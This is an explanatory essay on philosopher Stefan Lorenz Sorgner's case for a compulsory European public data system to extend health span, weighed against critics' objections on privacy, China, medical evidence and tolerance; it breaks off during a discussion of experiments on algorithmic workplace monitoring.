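# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner on Digital Surveillance, Big Data and Privacy

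## Who Sorgner is and what he claims about data

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (born 1973) is a German philosopher who teaches at John Cabot University in Rome. He writes mainly about Friedrich Nietzsche and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits and so live better lives. Sorgner expects governments and companies to end up collecting nearly all information about everyone, whether Europeans like it or not, and he thinks the medical benefits are too large to pass up. He therefore wants Europe to build its own public data system that serves health and protects freedom, and he accepts that most privacy would be lost. In his main book, he writes that his analysis "is not one about which I am happy", a line the anthropologist Natasha Beranek quotes in *We Have Always Been Cyborgs by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, her 2023 review for the magazine *Philosophy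 Now*.

Sorgner studied philosophy at King's College London and at Durham and took his doctorate at Jena. His early books are about Nietzsche. One of them, from 2010, argues that the dominant ideas of human dignity are products of history and are not universally binding. His work on Nietzsche also led him to transhumanism. In a 2009 article, he argued that Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, or overhuman, resembles the "posthuman" that some transhumanists hope people will become. Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known transhumanist philosophers, had wanted to keep Nietzsche and the movement apart, and the article started a debate among Nietzsche scholars and transhumanists. Sorgner later founded the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* with the sociologist James Hughes and is its editor-in-chief. His primer *On Transhumanism* came out in German in 2016 and in English in 2020.

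Sorgner's main statement of his view on data is *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, which Bristol University Press published in November 2021 and which his critics usually cite as 2022. Most of the book is about gene technology and ethics, though data takes up much of the second chapter. But in *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy*, the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford interprets Sorgner as considering data the most urgent of the many policy questions he raises.

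### The ideas the argument needs

Sorgner takes the word "transhumanism" from Julian Huxley, the biologist and first head of UNESCO, who used it in 1951 for humanity's attempt to overcome its limitations. In Q Magazine's *70 Years of Transumanism*, a 2021 interview, Sorgner concedes that this can sound banal, since people have always tried to do that. He defines transhumanism more precisely as "the technical attempt to significantly transcend the current limitations of persons", with the aim of making good lives more likely. He says "persons" rather than "humans" because he thinks some non-human animals are persons too.

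Sorgner uses "cyborg" more broadly than the usual sense of someone who is half machine. He reads "cybernetic organism" as "steered organism", since "cybernetic" derives from the Greek for "helmsman". On that reading, a child becomes a cyborg when its parents teach it to speak. Language is the first upgrade, and later ones include mathematics, history and vaccination. Gene editing and brain-computer interfaces steer the organism far more powerfully, but for Sorgner they continue something people have always done. In the same interview, he argues that since earlier upgrades made good lives more likely, there are good reasons to use the new ones. Anyone who objects to a chip under the skin therefore has to explain what is wrong with it in particular, beyond its being technology inside a body.

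Sorgner rejects utopianism. In *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, his reply to a group of critics, he defines a utopia as a worldwide arrangement that would make everyone happy, and for whose sake any means would be justified. The philosopher of technology Steven Umbrello, in *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion*, traces this rejection to the ideologies of the twentieth century, whose utopian promises left millions dead. Sorgner instead looks for solutions that are "as good as it gets". The reviewer Aleksandar Talovic (2022) highlights Sorgner's name for this general outlook, "positive pessimism", which holds that life contains a great deal of suffering and that technology can make it more bearable but never end it. Sorgner repeatedly acknowledges that his proposal on data is dangerous, but he offers it as the least bad course open to Europe, so a critic who wants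 to refute him has to show that some other course is better.

He is just as suspicious of any single picture of the good life. He thinks people's drives and bodies differ too much for any one substantive description to fit them all. In the reply to his critics, he mocks transhumanists whose ideal is "a superman on Viagra and a wonderwoman on Botox", and he allows that deafness could be an advantage in some settings. He would count a body that needed less food and water as enhanced if its owner had reason to want it. In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, an essay on the varieties of transhumanism, Sorgner (2026) says that "classic" transhumanism has a clear idea of perfection and that his own variety, which he now calls Euro-Transhumanism, does not. He associates the classic variety with Bostrom and with the Silicon Valley of Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel.

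If there are many good lives, people need room to pursue them, so Sorgner relies on negative freedom, the absence of coercion by other people or the state. Blackford calls it the book's key concept. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, made the term famous with his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. For Berlin, negative freedom concerns the area in which a person can act without interference from others. Blackford stresses that accepting the concept doesn't settle how large that area should be, a point Berlin also made. There has to be a frontier between private life and public authority, and Berlin thought its position was "a matter of argument, indeed of haggling". Liberals such as John Stuart Mill and Benjamin Constant wanted as much non-interference as was compatible with social life.

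Sorgner largely sides with Mill and Constant. In the passages Blackford quotes, Sorgner holds that people may do what they choose as long as they harm nobody else, including reshaping their own bodies, selecting embryos and genetically modifying their children. He even refuses to call a person insane for wanting a healthy leg removed. He does not claim he can prove any of this, and calls his commitment to freedom "an individual judgement on my part that, fortunately, today is widely shared". Questions such as how much freedom a person should have against someone who wants her data would have to be settled by Berlin's haggling.

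Sorgner denies that any one good fits everyone, so he needs to explain why governments should put enormous effort into increasing health span, the number of years a person lives in good health. His explanation is that most people think more healthy years make a good life more likely. Blackford notes that health span is the nearest thing to an all-purpose benefit in Sorgner's system, though Sorgner would not call it objectively good. In the 2026 essay, Sorgner reports that in some psychological studies as many as eighty per cent of respondents said they would want to live past 120 if they were still healthy. This gives his claim some support, but eighty per cent is the top of a range, and people's wish for a long healthy life is little guide to what they would give up to get one.

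In an interview published in 2016, Sorgner says that true immortality is not even conceivable but that "immortality" is a useful rhetorical device for a much longer health span. The interview appeared in *Transhumanismus*, a themed issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, a German magazine on computing and society. By 2026 he regards that use of the word as disingenuous, though he still wants a much longer health span. Beranek quotes a line from the book that describes ageing as "the worst mass murderer in the world".

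Sorgner links health span to data through what he calls predictive maintenance. Engineers use the term for monitoring a machine so closely that they can replace a part before it fails. Applied to the body, it means using continuous data to act before a disease develops. This requires data about the individual patient and a very large collection of data about everybody else, because researchers must learn which combinations of genes, habits and bodily changes come before which illnesses.

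### The internet panopticon and the argument in six steps

A panopticon, in Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design, is a prison in which one guard can watch any inmate and no inmate can tell whether the guard is looking. Sorgner's "internet panopticon" is a digital counterpart in which all the digital traces people leave can be linked to one another and watched permanently. Blackford, who quotes the definition, says these traces would include where people are at every moment, what they do online and offline (enough to infer a good deal about their psychology), and constantly updated biometric readings of their bodies. Sorgner uses the term "total digital surveillance" to mean collecting all of this about every person.

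Put in order, and following the book as Blackford and Umbrello quote it, the argument runs like this:

1. Most people believe that a longer health span makes a good life more likely, so governments have strong reason to pursue it.
2. Researchers can extend health span substantially only if they can analyse comprehensive personal data on genes, behaviour and ageing. The same data would also help science in general, the economy and political decision-making.
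3. These goals matter so much, and a Europe without data would fall so far behind China, that refusing to collect is not a realistic option. Some form of internet panopticon is coming.
4. An internet panopticon is very dangerous. In the wrong hands it could support totalitarian rule on a scale nobody has seen before, and it could crush the variety of good lives that a liberal society allows.
5. People value privacy because they fear punishment or condemnation for what others would learn about them. If a society strengthens negative freedom, so that people have fewer unjust sanctions to fear, and leaves the data almost entirely to algorithms, it can protect them without privacy.
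6. Europe should therefore collect everyone's data through a public institution, with compulsory participation, and use the data democratically. Sorgner calls the result "a European social credit system", by which he does not mean a copy of China's.

The first two steps give reasons for wanting the data. The third rules out going without it, and the rest of the argument is about limiting the harm. Sorgner's conclusion is more modest than the word "surveillance" might suggest. In a summary that Blackford quotes at length, he says he merely wished to show that total digital surveillance can be compatible with negative freedom, and that a public scheme looks like the most promising way to keep the data from serving mainly governments or private companies.

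### How the view developed, 2016 to 2026

Sorgner did not always recommend building such a system. When FIfF-Kommunikation asked him in 2016 where critical computer scientists should offer resistance, he soon turned to data. Combining gene analysis with very large genetic data sets was already revealing links between genes, diseases and responses to drugs, and he thought this knowledge could be invaluable. He then discussed Kuwait, whose government had announced that all residents would have to enter their DNA in a state database. He warned that hackers might get hold of the data and that employers and insurers would badly want it. "If something is digitally available," he said, "it is already publicly available." He found genetic privacy especially tricky because siblings share most of their genes, so one person's data also reveals something about the rest of the family.

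He advised computer scientists to be very reluctant to take part in anything that gives institutions the power to create "totalitarian and paternalistic structures". He said that the internet panopticon already existed and that it looked like an invitation to turn liberal systems into totalitarian ones. The concept, the medical hopes and the political fear were therefore all present five years before the book, but the public institution was not. If anything, the Kuwaiti example weighed against such an institution, since Sorgner described a state compelling everyone to hand over biological data as a highly problematic development.

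By 2021 Sorgner had reversed his recommendation. In 2016 he had asked computer scientists to withhold their help, but now, though he still feared totalitarian rule, he wanted Europe to build a digital surveillance system and govern it well. In the Q Magazine interview, which came out before the book, he said that privacy needed a dramatic rethink and that "digital surveillance needs to be embraced". He said the East Asian countries that had used digital data against Covid-19 had done significantly better than countries that put the right to privacy first, and he hoped Europe would learn from this. It is hard to tell whether the pandemic changed his mind or just gave him a good example. He argued that if algorithms did nearly all of the monitoring, a society could have both health and freedom, but "we would have to let go of privacy". The book, published that November, gave the full argument.

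The first detailed criticism of the data argument appeared in the Italian journal *Etica & Politica*, which published Umbrello's essay in 2023 and also published Blackford's. In his reply, Sorgner keeps his conclusion but dwells on the dangers. He is "extremely hesitant about sharing my own digital data" under present conditions, because in the West the data goes to the owners of big technology companies and nobody has yet built the means for using it democratically. He is also "terribly scared" that voters could one day hand a public data institution to authoritarian politicians. He still regards an EU institution as the best solution available. These positions are consistent, since a person can refuse to give data to existing companies and favour giving it to an institution that does not exist yet. But his support depends heavily on what that institution would turn out to be like.

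He has since returned to the subject under the name "Euro-Transhumanism". A symposium volume, *Latin America Replies to Transhumanism*, came out in May 2025 with eight essays on his book and a closing reply by Sorgner, "Glocal Challenges of Euro-Transhumanism". John Cabot University's announcement, *Prof. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's Philosophy of Transhumanism Through a Latin American Lens* (2025), lists nihilist ethics, education, genetic determinism and the freedom of cyborgs among the topics. It does not mention data, so it is not evidence that his position on data changed that year.

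In the abstract of his 2026 essay, Sorgner calls for a democratic "data social contract" to counter both corporate profit-seeking and surveillance by autocratic states, and he presents this as part of what distinguishes Euro-Transhumanism from the Silicon Valley kind. The monograph *Euro-Transhumanism* followed in May 2026 from Bristol University Press. As in 2021, his opponents are private companies and authoritarian governments, and he wants Europe to find a democratic route between them. But he has changed the label from "social credit system", which made most readers think of China, to "social contract", a highly respected phrase in European political thought. The new label suggests that the people whose data goes into the system have agreed to it, which does not obviously describe the compulsory scheme he defended in 2021.

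## Why he thinks comprehensive data collection cannot be avoided

Sorgner has two reasons for thinking that Europe has no real choice but to collect comprehensive data, and he tends not to separate them. He thinks researchers can't extend health span by much without such data. He also expects China to collect it whatever Europe does, and to grow rich and powerful from it. The two reasons need different evidence, because a good medical argument would give Europe a reason to collect data even if no other country did, while the argument from competition depends on what China is doing and what it gains by it.

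### From linked data to a longer health span

Predictive maintenance can lengthen health spans only if researchers find reliable warning signs in the linked records, doctors spot those signs in time, and early treatment prevents the disease. Sorgner wants the data to be as complete as possible. Some of it would come from an implanted RFID chip, a small radio tag that transmits readings from the body.

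Blackford says he lacks the expertise to assess this programme and assumes, for the sake of argument, that it would work. Sorgner supports it mostly with historical evidence. He told Q Magazine that average life expectancy had doubled in two hundred years and had risen by 15 years in Germany in the past fifty, though official German figures put the recent gain closer to ten. But most of that improvement came from clean water, vaccines, antibiotics, better heart treatment, less smoking and the like. None of these required a record of everybody's movements, though some did require data about individuals. For example, a long study that began in 1951, when about 40,000 British doctors voluntarily filled in a questionnaire about their smoking, helped to establish that cigarettes kill.

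Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, tested one step in the chain, from records to predictions. They took the design behind chatbots, which predict the next word in a text, and trained it to predict the next diagnosis in a person's life. Their model, Delphi-2M, estimates a person's future risk of more than 1,000 diseases from their past diagnoses, their age at each one, and their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 70, between 2006 and 2010. They kept back the other 100,639 participants for checking, then ran the model unchanged on the records of 1.93 million Danes.

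The researchers scored Delphi-2M's predictions by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a person who later develops a disease than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Among people of the same sex and similar age, Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases, and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. In a separate test, the researchers cut off the records at a fixed date, skipped a year and looked at who fell ill in the following year. The model scored 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark. It did about as well as the risk scores doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, but worse than HbA1c, a single blood test, for diabetes.

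Some of this supports Sorgner. The predictions improved as the researchers trained the model on more people, and the researchers suggest adding genomes and readings from wearable devices, which is close to what he asks for. The volunteers were also whiter, richer and better educated than Britain as a whole, and the model learned patterns created by how the records were collected. For example, it gave people with any other hospital record an eightfold higher rate of septicaemia, partly because hospitals make nearly all septicaemia diagnoses and some participants' hospital records were missing. Compulsory participation with complete records would remove much of this bias.

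A bigger database would not remove other limits. When the researchers simulated people's lives from the age of 60, Delphi-2M got about 17 per cent of diagnoses right in the first year and under 14 per cent twenty years later. Using age and sex alone gave 12 to 13 per cent. Shmatko and colleagues stress that chance strongly influences what happens to any one person. They also warn against treating the model's patterns as causes. Even if one illness often follows another, treating the first may not prevent the second, and collecting the same kind of record from everybody would not show whether it does. Finding out usually takes a trial in which some people get the treatment and others don't. The study did not test whether acting on the model's forecasts would keep anyone healthy for longer.

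The study also doesn't show that collection has to be total. The model used no genomes, location data or implants. Its data came from volunteers and from registers that Denmark already keeps, including one that has recorded hospital admissions since 1977. Danish residents don't choose to be in these registers, so Sorgner can fairly say that a liberal democracy already makes everyone contribute. But the register data used in the study was narrow. It covered diagnoses, deaths, sex and dates of birth, and lacked even weight and smoking. Delphi-2M therefore supports, at most, collecting some data about everyone, not recording everything about them.

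The researchers also trained a version of the model only on artificial life histories generated by the original, and it still scored 0.74. Some later research might therefore not need direct access to real people's records, although training the original model did. Total collection would probably help most with rare diseases and rare combinations of genes, where half a million volunteers yield only a handful of cases. Even there, pooling existing national registers would be an obvious first step.

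### The fear of falling behind China

In the passages Umbrello quotes, Sorgner says that science, political decision-making and the economy all need digital data. He argues that China collects this data while Europe holds back because of a "simple-minded and simplistic analysis" of freedom, so China gains economic and political power, European firms can't compete, and Europe "will have to pay China to get hold of the data". He predicts that Chinese people will keep visiting Europe mainly for its history and food. In his reply to critics, Sorgner sees no practical alternative to comprehensive data collection if Europe wants to keep its quality of life and social safety net. Il Sole 24 Ore's undated article *The alternative to the US and China on AI?* opens by calling personal data "the new oil" and places his call for mandatory data sharing in the context of the same rivalry.

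The worry has some basis. Freie Universität Berlin's *Inside China's digital leap* (2025), a notice about an interview with the China scholar Genia Kostka, presents China as the leader in adopting AI, especially in healthcare, with citizens who largely accept it because they see the benefits. Chen (2026), in *从研发、审批到落地，中英企业健康创新合作有哪些机遇和门槛*, quotes a British embassy official who says some smaller British biotech companies are turning to China for research and clinical trials because of lower cost, greater speed and larger scale. Scale may well include the number of patients, but the official didn't mention surveillance data, and Europe could make its trials cheaper and faster without collecting any new data about its citizens.

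The comparison with oil is also misleading. Once China burns a barrel of oil, nobody else can use it, but data can be copied, and medical findings spread even more easily. Delphi-2M was trained on data from British volunteers and worked nearly as well on Danes, whose data had not been used to train it. If Chinese researchers learned to slow ageing, Europeans might have to pay a great deal for the drugs, but they wouldn't need an internet panopticon of their own to benefit from them.

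Buying the data itself may not even be possible. China revised its rules on human genetic resources in November 2026. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) reports that foreign organisations may not collect such resources in China and can use them for research only together with Chinese institutions, in joint projects that need government approval. In one respect this is worse for Europe than Sorgner predicted, since money alone won't secure access. But the rules also require prior informed consent from the people who provide the material. The text of the rules doesn't show how well officials enforce them, but the consent requirement doesn't fit the picture of a state that simply takes everyone's data for research.

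Meanwhile, health data has been flowing the other way, from Britain to China. According to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an article from the medical publisher BMJ Group, one in five successful applications to use UK Biobank came from China, which worried intelligence officials in 2025. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its participants' data was on sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) linked three listings to approved research projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate had used a colleague's login to export the data. The files contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them. It still closed its research platform and, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), planned to reopen it in stages with stricter vetting of researchers.

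The leak is a serious problem for the volunteer model, which depends on trust. But a compulsory database would be open to the same kind of misuse, and its members, unlike UK Biobank's, couldn't withdraw afterwards. The leak also weakens the idea that China already has the data Europe will need, since scientists in China evidently thought a voluntary British collection was worth applying for.

### The pandemic comparison

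Sorgner's main example of countries gaining from digital data is Covid-19. East Asian countries did have lower death rates than Europe when he made the comparison in 2021. South Korea traced contacts through card payments and phone locations, and Taiwan used phone signals to check that people stayed in quarantine.

But these places differed from Europe in many other ways. Several had lived through SARS in 2003, and South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, in 2015, so they had laws and laboratories ready. They tested and quarantined early, and people were quick to wear masks. Taiwan is an island and controlled its borders strictly. Japan also had a low death rate, although its contact-tracing app failed to alert many users for months. New Zealand and Australia did very well in the same period, mainly by closing their borders. These cases would be hard to explain if data collection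 had made most of the difference.

China's own record with digital tools was mixed. MERICS (2020), a Berlin institute that studies China, found that these tools had improved medical research, treatment and resource management. But the QR health codes on people's phones only partly worked, companies and local officials misused personal data, and leaks led to discrimination against people from badly affected areas. When the government dropped its restrictions in December 2022, the virus spread through most of the country within weeks.

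Digital tracing probably helped where it was added to fast testing and quarantine. But tracing uses a few weeks of location data to find the people an infected person has met, so even a clear success would be weak evidence that decades of data on genes and behaviour can slow ageing.

### What Europe permits and what China does

Sorgner oversimplifies both regimes when he contrasts them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, bans the processing of health and genetic data but makes exceptions, including for explicit consent and for scientific research. The research exception applies if EU or national law provides for it and researchers use safeguards such as replacing names with codes. It allows a country to let researchers work without asking each person, as Denmark does with its registers. Researchers may also reuse data collected for another purpose,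 and a newer EU law, the European Health Data Space Regulation, should widen their access to health records.

The regulation allows organisations to collect only the data that a stated purpose needs, so they may not collect everything about everyone in case it proves useful. Sorgner is therefore right that his proposal would require a change in the law. But European researchers often complain that member states apply the research exception differently, which slows down studies across borders. Europe could fix that without anything close to total digital surveillance.

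What foreigners call China's social credit system is a collection of separate schemes, with no single score for each citizen. Courts keep a blacklist of people who have defied their judgments and bar them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Regulators keep records on companies, and some cities have tried out points schemes for residents. *Nudging in the digital Age* summarises a January 2018 lecture in which the political scientist Maximilian Mayer predicted that the single, all-embracing system would not appear as advertised and that many separate systems were more likely. That is roughly what happened. Guidelines from the Communist Party and the government in March 2025 dealt with shared records, penalties and ways to restore one's credit, but did not introduce a national personal score.

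In Table.Media's *Some things can also be found in a very similar form* (2024), Marianne von Blomberg, an expert in Chinese law, finds close parallels to parts of the system at European authorities. *From datafication to data state* compares the system's financial side with Schufa in Germany and FICO in the United States, private companies that rate people's creditworthiness.

China has also had a Personal Information Protection Law since November 2021, and it resembles the European regulation in many respects. Companies need a legal ground, often consent, to handle personal data. If they rely on consent, they must ask for it separately for sensitive data such as health records, biometrics and location. The law also covers state bodies, but they may process the data their legal duties require and needn't notify people when doing so would impede those duties. In practice the law restrains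 Alibaba far more than it restrains the police. In 2017, Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. This is probably the closest China has come to gathering biological data on an entire population, and the purpose was political control.

Sorgner uses China as proof that his plan is feasible. When the sociologist Steve Fuller objected that the administration it needed was "incredibly utopian", Sorgner answered that one nation had already built a comparable infrastructure. But China's blacklists, company records and police databases don't form a system that links everyone's genes, habits and ageing for medical research. China's example shows that a state can watch people very closely, but it is still an open question whether a state can use that surveillance to lengthen health spans.

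### The American commission and the smallpox vaccine

Umbrello objects to the form of the competition argument, which he sums up as "because China is doing it, we must do it also, but democratically". It reminds him of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained some of its internal papers through freedom-of-information requests. By Umbrello's account, a presentation on Chinese technology described credit cards and private cars as "legacy systems" that slowed the adoption of AI in America. It also pointed to the Chinese government's support for the industry and to the use of facial and DNA data. Another passage called mass surveillance a "killer application" for AI, though the same report described the consequences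 in China as "draconian".

Umbrello takes these papers to imply that America should remove its own obstacles, including rules that protect citizens' data. This is partly his inference, since a slide about a rival's advantages isn't a recommendation. But the two cases are similar in that the rival's conduct becomes the standard and protections at home start to look like handicaps.

Sorgner accepts the parallel but denies that it is a criticism. The smallpox vaccine works, he says, so "if they are doing it, so should we", and its use across the world eradicated the disease. He is right that copying a rival can be sensible. But copying the vaccine was sensible because there was good evidence that it worked, and nobody can yet show a similar gain in health span from Chinese data collection. Vaccination was also not a race, because each country that vaccinated made its neighbours safer, whereas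 Sorgner forecasts that China's gain will be Europe's loss.

The history of eradication doesn't support the case for total coverage either. In its later years the campaign relied less on vaccinating whole populations and more on finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case. The analogy could support the health argument if the medical benefits turn out to be large, but it gives little support to the claim that Europe must collect data because China does.

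### Whether it will happen and whether it should

Blackford reads Sorgner as holding that the internet panopticon is both inevitable and desirable. Sorgner comes closest to calling it inevitable when he says his goals are so important that "not collecting data is not a realistic option in practice". This makes more sense as advice than as a forecast, because the reason he gives is the importance of the goals, and societies often fail to do important things. The advice is that Europeans would be foolish not to collect data, given what they want.

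The competition argument counts against the forecast. If Europe were bound to collect the data, it could not fall behind by refusing, yet Sorgner describes a future in which this happens, including details about its restaurants. He may think Europe would eventually give in once it felt the effects of falling behind. But then the prediction depends on how severe those effects are and on voters deciding that privacy isn't worth it.

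It is much easier to defend the weaker forecast that somebody will hold a lot of information about Europeans whatever they decide. Phones, shops and hospitals already produce huge amounts of data, and sensors keep getting cheaper. Sorgner complains that much of this data now goes to the owners of big technology companies. That is a good reason to argue about who should control existing data, and perhaps to bring some of it under public control. But it doesn't support making people carry chips that produce new data. To justify the chips, Sorgner needs to show that Europe should require them, and the medical case for that is still unproven.

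## What would protect people once privacy is gone

Even if the medical case for comprehensive data collection is good, Sorgner would still have to show that people can live freely when they can keep little to themselves. His answer depends on his view of why people want privacy.

### Why people want privacy, according to Sorgner

In an April 2020 interview with Dinorah Delfin, *The Future of Digital Surveillance and Healthcare*, Sorgner discussed two explanations of why privacy matters. On the property theory, people's data belongs to them and is an extension of them, so a government that takes it robs them. On the sanctions theory, privacy protects people against punishment and condemnation. He thinks both can be true. He replies to the first that the state would not be robbing people, because it would help pay for universal health insurance in return for their data. But people couldn't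 refuse this exchange, so it looks more like a tax than a sale, though it may still be fair.

In the book, Sorgner gives the property theory little weight, and Blackford agrees. Legislators created patents and copyright mainly to encourage people to invent and write, whereas people want to control their medical records for quite different reasons.

The sanctions theory matters far more to the argument. In the passage Blackford quotes, Sorgner lists taking strong drugs, supporting euthanasia and living polyamorously as examples of what people hide. The sanction might come from a court, an employer or disapproving neighbours. Sorgner objects to sanctions for acts that directly harm nobody else, but he accepts sanctions in general and wants society to catch and punish murderers. His most provocative example, in the interview with Delfin, is incest between consenting adults, which is a crime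 in Germany but not in Spain.

If privacy only protects people from unjust sanctions, a society that gets rid of those sanctions can do without it. This explains why Sorgner told Q Magazine, "When choosing between health and privacy we should go for freedom," even though freedom isn't one of the two options. He believes that people who say they cherish privacy really cherish the freedom it protects. He told Delfin that a society forced to choose between health and privacy should choose health. In his view, it can do so without losing that freedom, as long as it protects freedom in some other way.

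Sorgner's two substitutes for privacy are meant to prevent unjust punishment at different stages. To punish me unjustly, someone usually has to find something out about me and then want to punish me for it. Monitoring by algorithms should stop them finding out, because human beings would see the data only in emergencies and other exceptional circumstances. A stronger norm of negative freedom should remove the wish to punish, by making both everyday attitudes and the law more tolerant. Either would be enough if it worked perfectly, but neither will, so each has to protect people when the other fails.

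### Reputation, private talk and sanctuary

Blackford first objects that privacy protects more than the sanctions theory allows. He draws on the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argued in 2007 that freedom is worth little to people whose reputation is ruined, because they need others to employ them, befriend them and listen to them. Many facts can ruin the reputation of someone who has done nothing wrong. Solove's examples include mental illness, suicide attempts, unemployment, illiteracy and AIDS. Sorgner could accept all this fairly easily by counting shunning as a social sanction and saying that a tolerant society would shun fewer people.

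A story from the Czech novelist Milan Kundera, which Blackford also uses, is harder to fit in. After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the police secretly recorded the writer Jan Procházka talking with his friend Václav Černý. Around 1970 they began broadcasting the recordings to discredit Procházka. Kundera recalls that this nearly worked, because in private people run down their friends, tell dirty jokes and try out outrageous ideas. Listeners thought less of Procházka at first, but gradually came to see the broadcasts themselves as the scandal.

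The public stopped condemning the victim because they decided that nobody should have been listening. Kundera calls respect for the difference between private and public an "indispensable condition" of living free. Sorgner might take comfort from the public's change of mind, but people became tolerant here by coming to respect privacy, which makes it hard to see how tolerance could replace privacy.

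Blackford cites a third writer, Shoshana Zuboff, the social psychologist who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She compares private life to the old idea of sanctuary, a sacred place where rulers could not reach a fugitive. Blackford finds much of her book overblown but thinks she is right about this. People may need somewhere to withdraw to even if nobody would punish them for what they did there. Two people who know that a microphone is on will probably talk differently, however broad-minded the listener. If so, the sanctions theory is at best incomplete.

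Sorgner's second substitute might help here. Blackford grants that it makes no sense to feel shame in front of an algorithm, which has no consciousness and can't think badly of anyone. Perhaps a home remains a sanctuary if only software is watching, but people don't always react that way. *I had eyes on me to help me* reports on interviews with older adults with mild cognitive impairment who had lived with sensors that recorded how they walked around the house. Most were positive, and some felt safer. Yet they saw the sensors as a way for other people to watch them, and some stopped walking about undressed or wore thick coats indoors. Some were reassured to learn that the sensors captured only a silhouette. These people had done nothing that anyone would punish, but they still didn't want to be seen.

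Sorgner replies that he doesn't underestimate privacy, pointing to the warnings about abuse in his book and his reluctance to share his own data. These worries are plainly sincere, but they all concern what companies or politicians might do with the information, so they fit the sanctions theory or the property theory. He doesn't discuss private jokes or the need for a retreat. Someone can fear misuse and still undervalue privacy in the way Blackford means, so I don't think the reply answers him.

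### Whether tolerance would arrive in time

Blackford next objects that he sees little sign of tolerance spreading anywhere near as fast as new technology, which has repeatedly become ubiquitous within a few years. He agrees with Solove, who had considered the hope that people would stop condemning each other once everyone's faults were visible, but thought it more likely that reputations would collapse overnight and old mistakes would block people's futures. Blackford mentions the American conflict over abortion, in which the Supreme Court removed constitutional protection in 2022, and online campaigns to get people sacked for what they have said.

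Sorgner comes closest to an answer in his reply to another critic, Steve Fuller, where he says that cultures can change quickly. His examples are that Germany turned from a totalitarian state into a liberal democracy less than eighty years ago, and that same-sex marriage came only about sixty years after homosexual acts were decriminalised. But Germany's turn to democracy followed total military defeat and occupation, and sixty years is most of a lifetime. West Germany largely decriminalised sex between men in 1969, and Germany introduced same-sex marriage in 2017. A man whose private life became public in 1970 would probably have retired before the second reform.

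Privacy also helped tolerance grow in the history of gay rights. Reformers argued that private morality was not the law's business, and in 1967 Parliament legalised sex between men over 21 in England and Wales, but only "in private". If the police had been able to track everybody's movements in the 1950s, they could have prosecuted far more of the men whom the reform later protected. Sorgner can reply that tolerance has to come before surveillance, but he also thinks that Europe is already falling behind China and can't wait.

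Tolerance can also decline, and the data would remain. An American woman who had a legal abortion in 2020 does not need to fear prosecution for it now, but a complete record could still reveal it to a hostile employer or relative.

Sorgner's own liberalism creates a further difficulty. A parliament can repeal bad laws, but it can't make people think well of their neighbours. Sorgner uses "violence" so broadly that it includes telling parents they acted wrongly. But he also says that violent acts can be immoral and still deserve to be legal, and that he doesn't want to censor the ideas he attacks. People would therefore remain free to condemn each other. Those who want a more tolerant culture would have to persuade them not to, and nobody can guarantee that this will happen before the chips are ready.

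### Taking advice from an algorithm and being watched by one

Sorgner cites *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) to show that people would be comfortable with algorithmic monitoring. In one of the paper's experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the true weight. Participants moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when they thought it came from other people. The gaps were similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37 against 21 per cent) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38 against 26 per cent).

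Sorgner cautiously infers that people are also less afraid of being monitored by algorithms than by other people. Blackford objects that this doesn't follow. People can trust a program to guess a stranger's weight and still not want it to know their own. A very accurate algorithm might even frighten them more, because it could work out things they never revealed. The experiments can't settle this, since no participant was deciding whether to let an algorithm watch them. Logg and colleagues found that even the preference for algorithms as advisers weakened when people could choose their own judgment instead, and among professional forecasters. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings split about equally.

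Sorgner would have done better to cite Raveendhran and Fast (2021), *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, who tested monitoring directly in five experiments with 3,499 people. In the first, 79 per cent of 117 students chose to be tracked during a test by an algorithm rather than a human analyst. In the second, 215 business students rated two similar jobs at companies that tracked employees' social interactions with electronic badges. On a seven-point scale, their likelihood of accepting averaged 3.5 if an algorithm analysed the data and 2.7 if a person did. The students expected to worry less about being judged by the algorithm and so to feel freer, and this statistically explained much of the difference. That is good evidence for part of the sanctions theory, because it suggests that fear of judgment is one reason people dislike being watched. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates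 2.0*, many users of an AI therapy tool similarly said they found it easier to admit things to a program that wouldn't judge them.

But the fourth experiment shows how little the switch to algorithms achieves. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,063 American adults to imagine working at a firm with one of four arrangements, and then asked whether they liked the situation there:

| Who analyses the tracking data | Share who liked the situation |
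|---|---|
| Nobody (no monitoring) | 82.4% |
| An algorithm | 47.4% |
| A human stranger | 40.4% |
| A human co-worker | 41.4% |

Human monitoring lowered approval of the imaginary firm by over 40 percentage points, and monitoring by an algorithm lowered it by six or seven points less. In the fifth experiment, some participants considered an optional smartwatch meant to improve their health. They expected to feel less judged by an algorithm than by a person, but they still rated how judged they would feel by the algorithm at 4.9 out of 7.

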